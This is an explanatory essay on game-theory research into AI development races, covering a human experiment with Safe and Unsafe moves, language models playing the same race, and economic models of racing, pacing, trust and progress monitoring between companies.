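*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment that put several hundred people in a simplified race online and recorded how they responded to each other. Experiments like this are useful because nobody can rerun the autumn of 2026 with a longer delay at Anthropic to see whether its rivals would have copied the delay or exploited it.

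### A race between two players

Each participant ran a company competing with one other. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe or Unsafe development.

| Player's choice | Payment if the rival plays Safe | Payment if the rival plays Unsafe | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1 step |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.5 steps |

Unsafe pays 1.4 units more whatever the rival does, and it is also faster. These payments are small compared with the prize of 100 units (worth £2), which goes to whoever is ahead at the end. Players who tie get 50 each. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one, so players don't know which round will be the last. The average race lasts nine rounds.

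The only penalty for playing Unsafe is a possible setback at the end of the race, which only the winner or players who tie can suffer. A setback takes away everything the player earned in the race. Its probability is a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe. The researchers set the maximum at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups.

Suppose the maximum setback risk is 60% and the race ends after five rounds. Player A chooses Unsafe in the first two rounds and Safe in the other three, while player B always chooses Safe. A finishes with 6 steps to B's 5. A has earned 2 × 2.4 + 3 × 1 = 7.8 from the rounds, or 107.8 with the prize. A's setback risk is 60% × 2/5, or 24%, so A gets about 82 on average (0.76 × 107.8). B gets 4.2. If A had always played Safe too, they would have tied and received 55 each. A would have done even better by playing Unsafe just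 once, which is enough to win by half a step. The setback risk would then be 12%, and A would get about 94 on average.

A player who always chooses Safe is therefore easy to exploit. But if both players always choose Unsafe, they tie with 60 each before the setback and average 24 each after it, less than half of what they would get if both chose Safe.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If players could choose only between always Safe and always Unsafe, both playing Safe and both playing Unsafe would be equilibria at maximum risks of 60% and 90%, as in the stag hunt described earlier. But players can change moves between rounds, so always playing Safe is never an equilibrium. A player can gain by choosing Unsafe in one round. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies. At 90%, the only equilibrium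 was for both players to start with Safe and then copy the rival's previous move. At 10% and 60%, both players ended up choosing Unsafe.

### What people did

The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and based their main analysis on 338. Before collecting data, they registered two main predictions. They expected participants to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a participant's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that participant played Unsafe.

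Neither prediction held. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, even though a winner who chose Unsafe at the 90% maximum had about an even chance of losing everything. Their appetite for risk made no detectable difference. The researchers later added the group with a 10% maximum, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns after seeing the data, so it is more likely to be a fluke. In the strongest pattern, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the rival's previous move was Unsafe as when it was Safe. At that ratio, a player who chose Unsafe 45% of the time after a Safe move would choose it 66% of the time after an Unsafe one.

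People tended to follow Safe with Safe as well as Unsafe with Unsafe, which is mildly encouraging for developers who hope that rivals will copy restraint. But this doesn't prove that one move caused the next, because two players who have both become more aggressive over several rounds will also look as if they are copying each other.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead. That result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). But when a player had just chosen Unsafe and their rival Safe, players who were further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. They may have been ahead because they often chose Unsafe.

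The experiment also leaves out much of what makes AI development dangerous. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Players were anonymous and met only once, so they had no reputation to protect. They couldn't make promises, there was no regulator, and the sums of money were small.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, repeated the race with seven language models as players. Each model played 30 two-company races against a copy of itself.

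| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | What best predicted the next choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 56% | Rival's previous move |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Size of the lead or deficit |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's previous move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | No single factor |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% | Rival's previous move |
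| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

Players who choose Unsafe about equally often can still play very differently. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its rival's previous move barely predicted its choices. Claude Opus 5 averaged 33% because it played Unsafe almost every time at the lowest maximum risk and almost never at the higher ones. Two players who both follow that pattern earn more than two who always play Safe or two who always play Unsafe. Over nine rounds with a 10% maximum risk, two players who always choose Unsafe earn an average of 61 each, compared with 59 for two who always choose Safe. At 60%, the Unsafe pair would average only 27.

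People's play was also much more varied. Pham and colleagues sorted players' first five rounds into eleven common patterns, which covered all but about an eighth of the players. People showed all eleven patterns, while every Claude Opus 5 player followed one of two.

When the instructions described a company's executive as keen on risk instead of very cautious, the language models' share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own appetite for risk had made no detectable difference. Simulations that use language models to study rivalry between AI companies may therefore reflect the prompt more than the incentives.

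It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model that wasn't among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly answered only 22% of questions about how a move changes the state of the race and 17% of questions about expected payoffs. Claude Opus 5 would probably do far better, but a model can return a valid move without understanding the game.

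Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model shows a steady trend, and a trend would be hard to interpret because adding companies also changes what each company earns. In each round, the companies share 4 units in proportion to their speed, and each Safe company pays 1 for its precautions. If every company plays Safe, each earns 4/2 − 1 = 1 in a two-company race but loses 0.2 in a five-company race.

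The larger races offer some support for the idea that falling behind encourages risk. With no description of its executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in any position.

### When racing and pacing can both last

The experiments used a setback that hits one player, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026) analyses a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. The paper uses a mathematical model, so it shows what profit-seeking companies would do under its assumptions, not what real companies have done.

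Each of the two companies chooses how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change its speed at any time. The frontier is the capability of whichever company is ahead. The safety threshold represents the level of capability that alignment research and public institutions can handle, and it rises at a steady rate, slower than full speed. Disaster is possible whenever the frontier is above the threshold, and only then. The chance of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, can grow as the frontier moves further above the threshold.

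Racing means always developing at full speed, while pacing roughly means keeping the frontier at the safety threshold. A leader slightly above the threshold typically pauses until safety or its rival catches up, and a trailing company develops at full speed until it catches up.

Whether pacing can last depends on how the hazard compares with the profits from going faster. In an invented example, a company's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 40% a year, its rival's progress at full speed lowers them by 30%, and safety advances at half of full speed. For simplicity, the hazard is constant whenever the frontier is above the threshold.

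| Hazard | Equilibria |
| --- | --- |
| Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| From 5% to 20% a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above 20% a year | Pacing, but not racing |

The 5% cutoff comes from comparing joint racing with joint pacing. If both companies race, each one's profits grow by 10% a year (40 minus 30). If both pace at half speed, profits grow by 5%. Racing adds five percentage points of growth, which is worthwhile if the hazard is less than 5% a year. A company that goes at full speed gets at least the joint racing payoff whatever its rival does, so no promise from the rival would persuade it to pace.

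The 20% cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever the leader does. By slowing to half speed, the leader gives up 20 points of growth from its own progress, but it keeps the frontier at the safety threshold and avoids the hazard until its rival catches up. Slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds 20%. In general, if g is the speed at which safety advances as a fraction of full speed, α is the gain from a company's own progress and β is the loss from its rival's, this cutoff is (1 − g)α and the other is (1 − g)(α − β).

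In the middle region, the outcome can depend on what each company expects its rival to do. Suppose the hazard is 10% a year and both companies discount future profits at 20% a year. If they start level at the safety threshold, each company's future profits are worth 6.7 times its current annual profit if both pace, but only 5 times if both race. Both would prefer to pace, but a company that expects its rival to race whatever happens does best by racing too, much as in the stag hunt. The model doesn't determine which equilibrium the companies will reach, so a chief executive's prediction about a competitor matters most in this region.

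Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 2.5% and 10%, and the companies with a 10% hazard would be at the upper edge of the middle region.

#### Hidden progress

Developers use models in-house before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens if rivals see a company's progress only after a delay. A company that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. In the middle region, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above, pacing can last with a delay of up to about 2.4 years when the hazard is 10%, but only about five months when the hazard is 6%. The exact figures depend on invented numbers, but they show that companies need to see each other's progress sooner when the danger is only just large enough to justify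 pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, which Amodei proposed the same month, could shorten the delay.

#### What the pacing model leaves out

Both companies in this model know the hazard, whereas real developers disagree about it. In the example, a company that estimated the hazard at 3% would race even if it were certain its rival would pace. Evidence about the hazard might do more to change its mind than reassurance about the rival.

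Safety also advances at a fixed speed in the model, so moving researchers from capabilities to alignment, as Anthropic did in November, would not change the threshold. The model omits governments, as well as recruits and customers who reward a cautious reputation. Including them would probably favour pacing. Including leaks of research methods probably would too, since a company that raced would keep less of its lead. A third or fourth company would probably make pacing harder, as extra rivals do in the stag hunt. Companies in the model also care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that they would pace more readily if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

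The conclusion that more danger encourages restraint depends on companies earning good profits without winning outright. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds nearly the opposite for a race in which the winner takes almost everything. A higher risk of catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which competitors deploy dangerous AI even though they expect a loss on average. Companies in such a race have little to protect by waiting, since they earn little unless they come first.

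*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats governments as the players and finds conditions in which both would prefer a joint pause but each fears that the other would exploit it.

### When information about a rival raises the risk

More openness helps pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, but it can do harm in *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). *Racing to Ruin* assumes that a company that stops development can never restart, and that its rival notices the stop after a random delay. If noticing usually takes too long, racing forever is an equilibrium and disaster is certain to come eventually.

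In a version of the model with distrust, each company suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. In the case where both would rather stop immediately if the other did, the outcome depends on how much they trust each other. At low trust, the companies always race until disaster. At intermediate trust, they may stop at once or race until disaster. At high trust, two companies that are both willing to stop are unlikely to race forever.

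When trust is intermediate, faster detection can discourage companies from stopping, because a company that will soon know whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and see. If both wait, neither stops. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than none, because it can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early. That equilibrium returns only when detection becomes very fast.

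*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found a different danger in teams knowing too much. In its model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of safety. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than reducing safety does. Each team also has a level of "enmity", which ranges from 0 if it doesn't mind who wins to 1 if it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

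With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

When every team's capability is known, the leader can match its safety to its lead. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.9 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.9, which leaves a 10% chance of disaster. A leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1, which leaves a 90% chance. Teams that don't know any team's capability can't tell whether the race is close, so they choose one level of safety for every situation. With two teams and these numbers, they choose complete safety.

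Teams are sometimes safer when they know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. If enmity and μ are both 0.5, two teams face a 78% chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability, and a 67% chance when they also know each other's. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) likewise finds that countries compete less when they discover that their capabilities are far apart, but have more reason to cut corners when they discover that they are close.

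Armstrong and colleagues' result depends on some strong assumptions. Each team chooses its safety level once, and only one team wins. Teams can't respond to a rival cutting corners, negotiate a slowdown or build a reputation for caution. Developers in 2026 also can't be completely ignorant of each other's capabilities, since they can test each other's public models on the day of release.

The kind of information companies share also matters. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how close their rivals are, so a leader can judge how much it can invest in safety and still stay ahead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, companies see whether a rival is keeping to the agreed pace, so they can reward restraint and respond to cheating. The log-perplexity scores that OpenAI published in November provide both kinds of information. An evaluator who reported only whether a company was within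 an agreed limit would show rivals whether it was complying without revealing the exact size of the gap.
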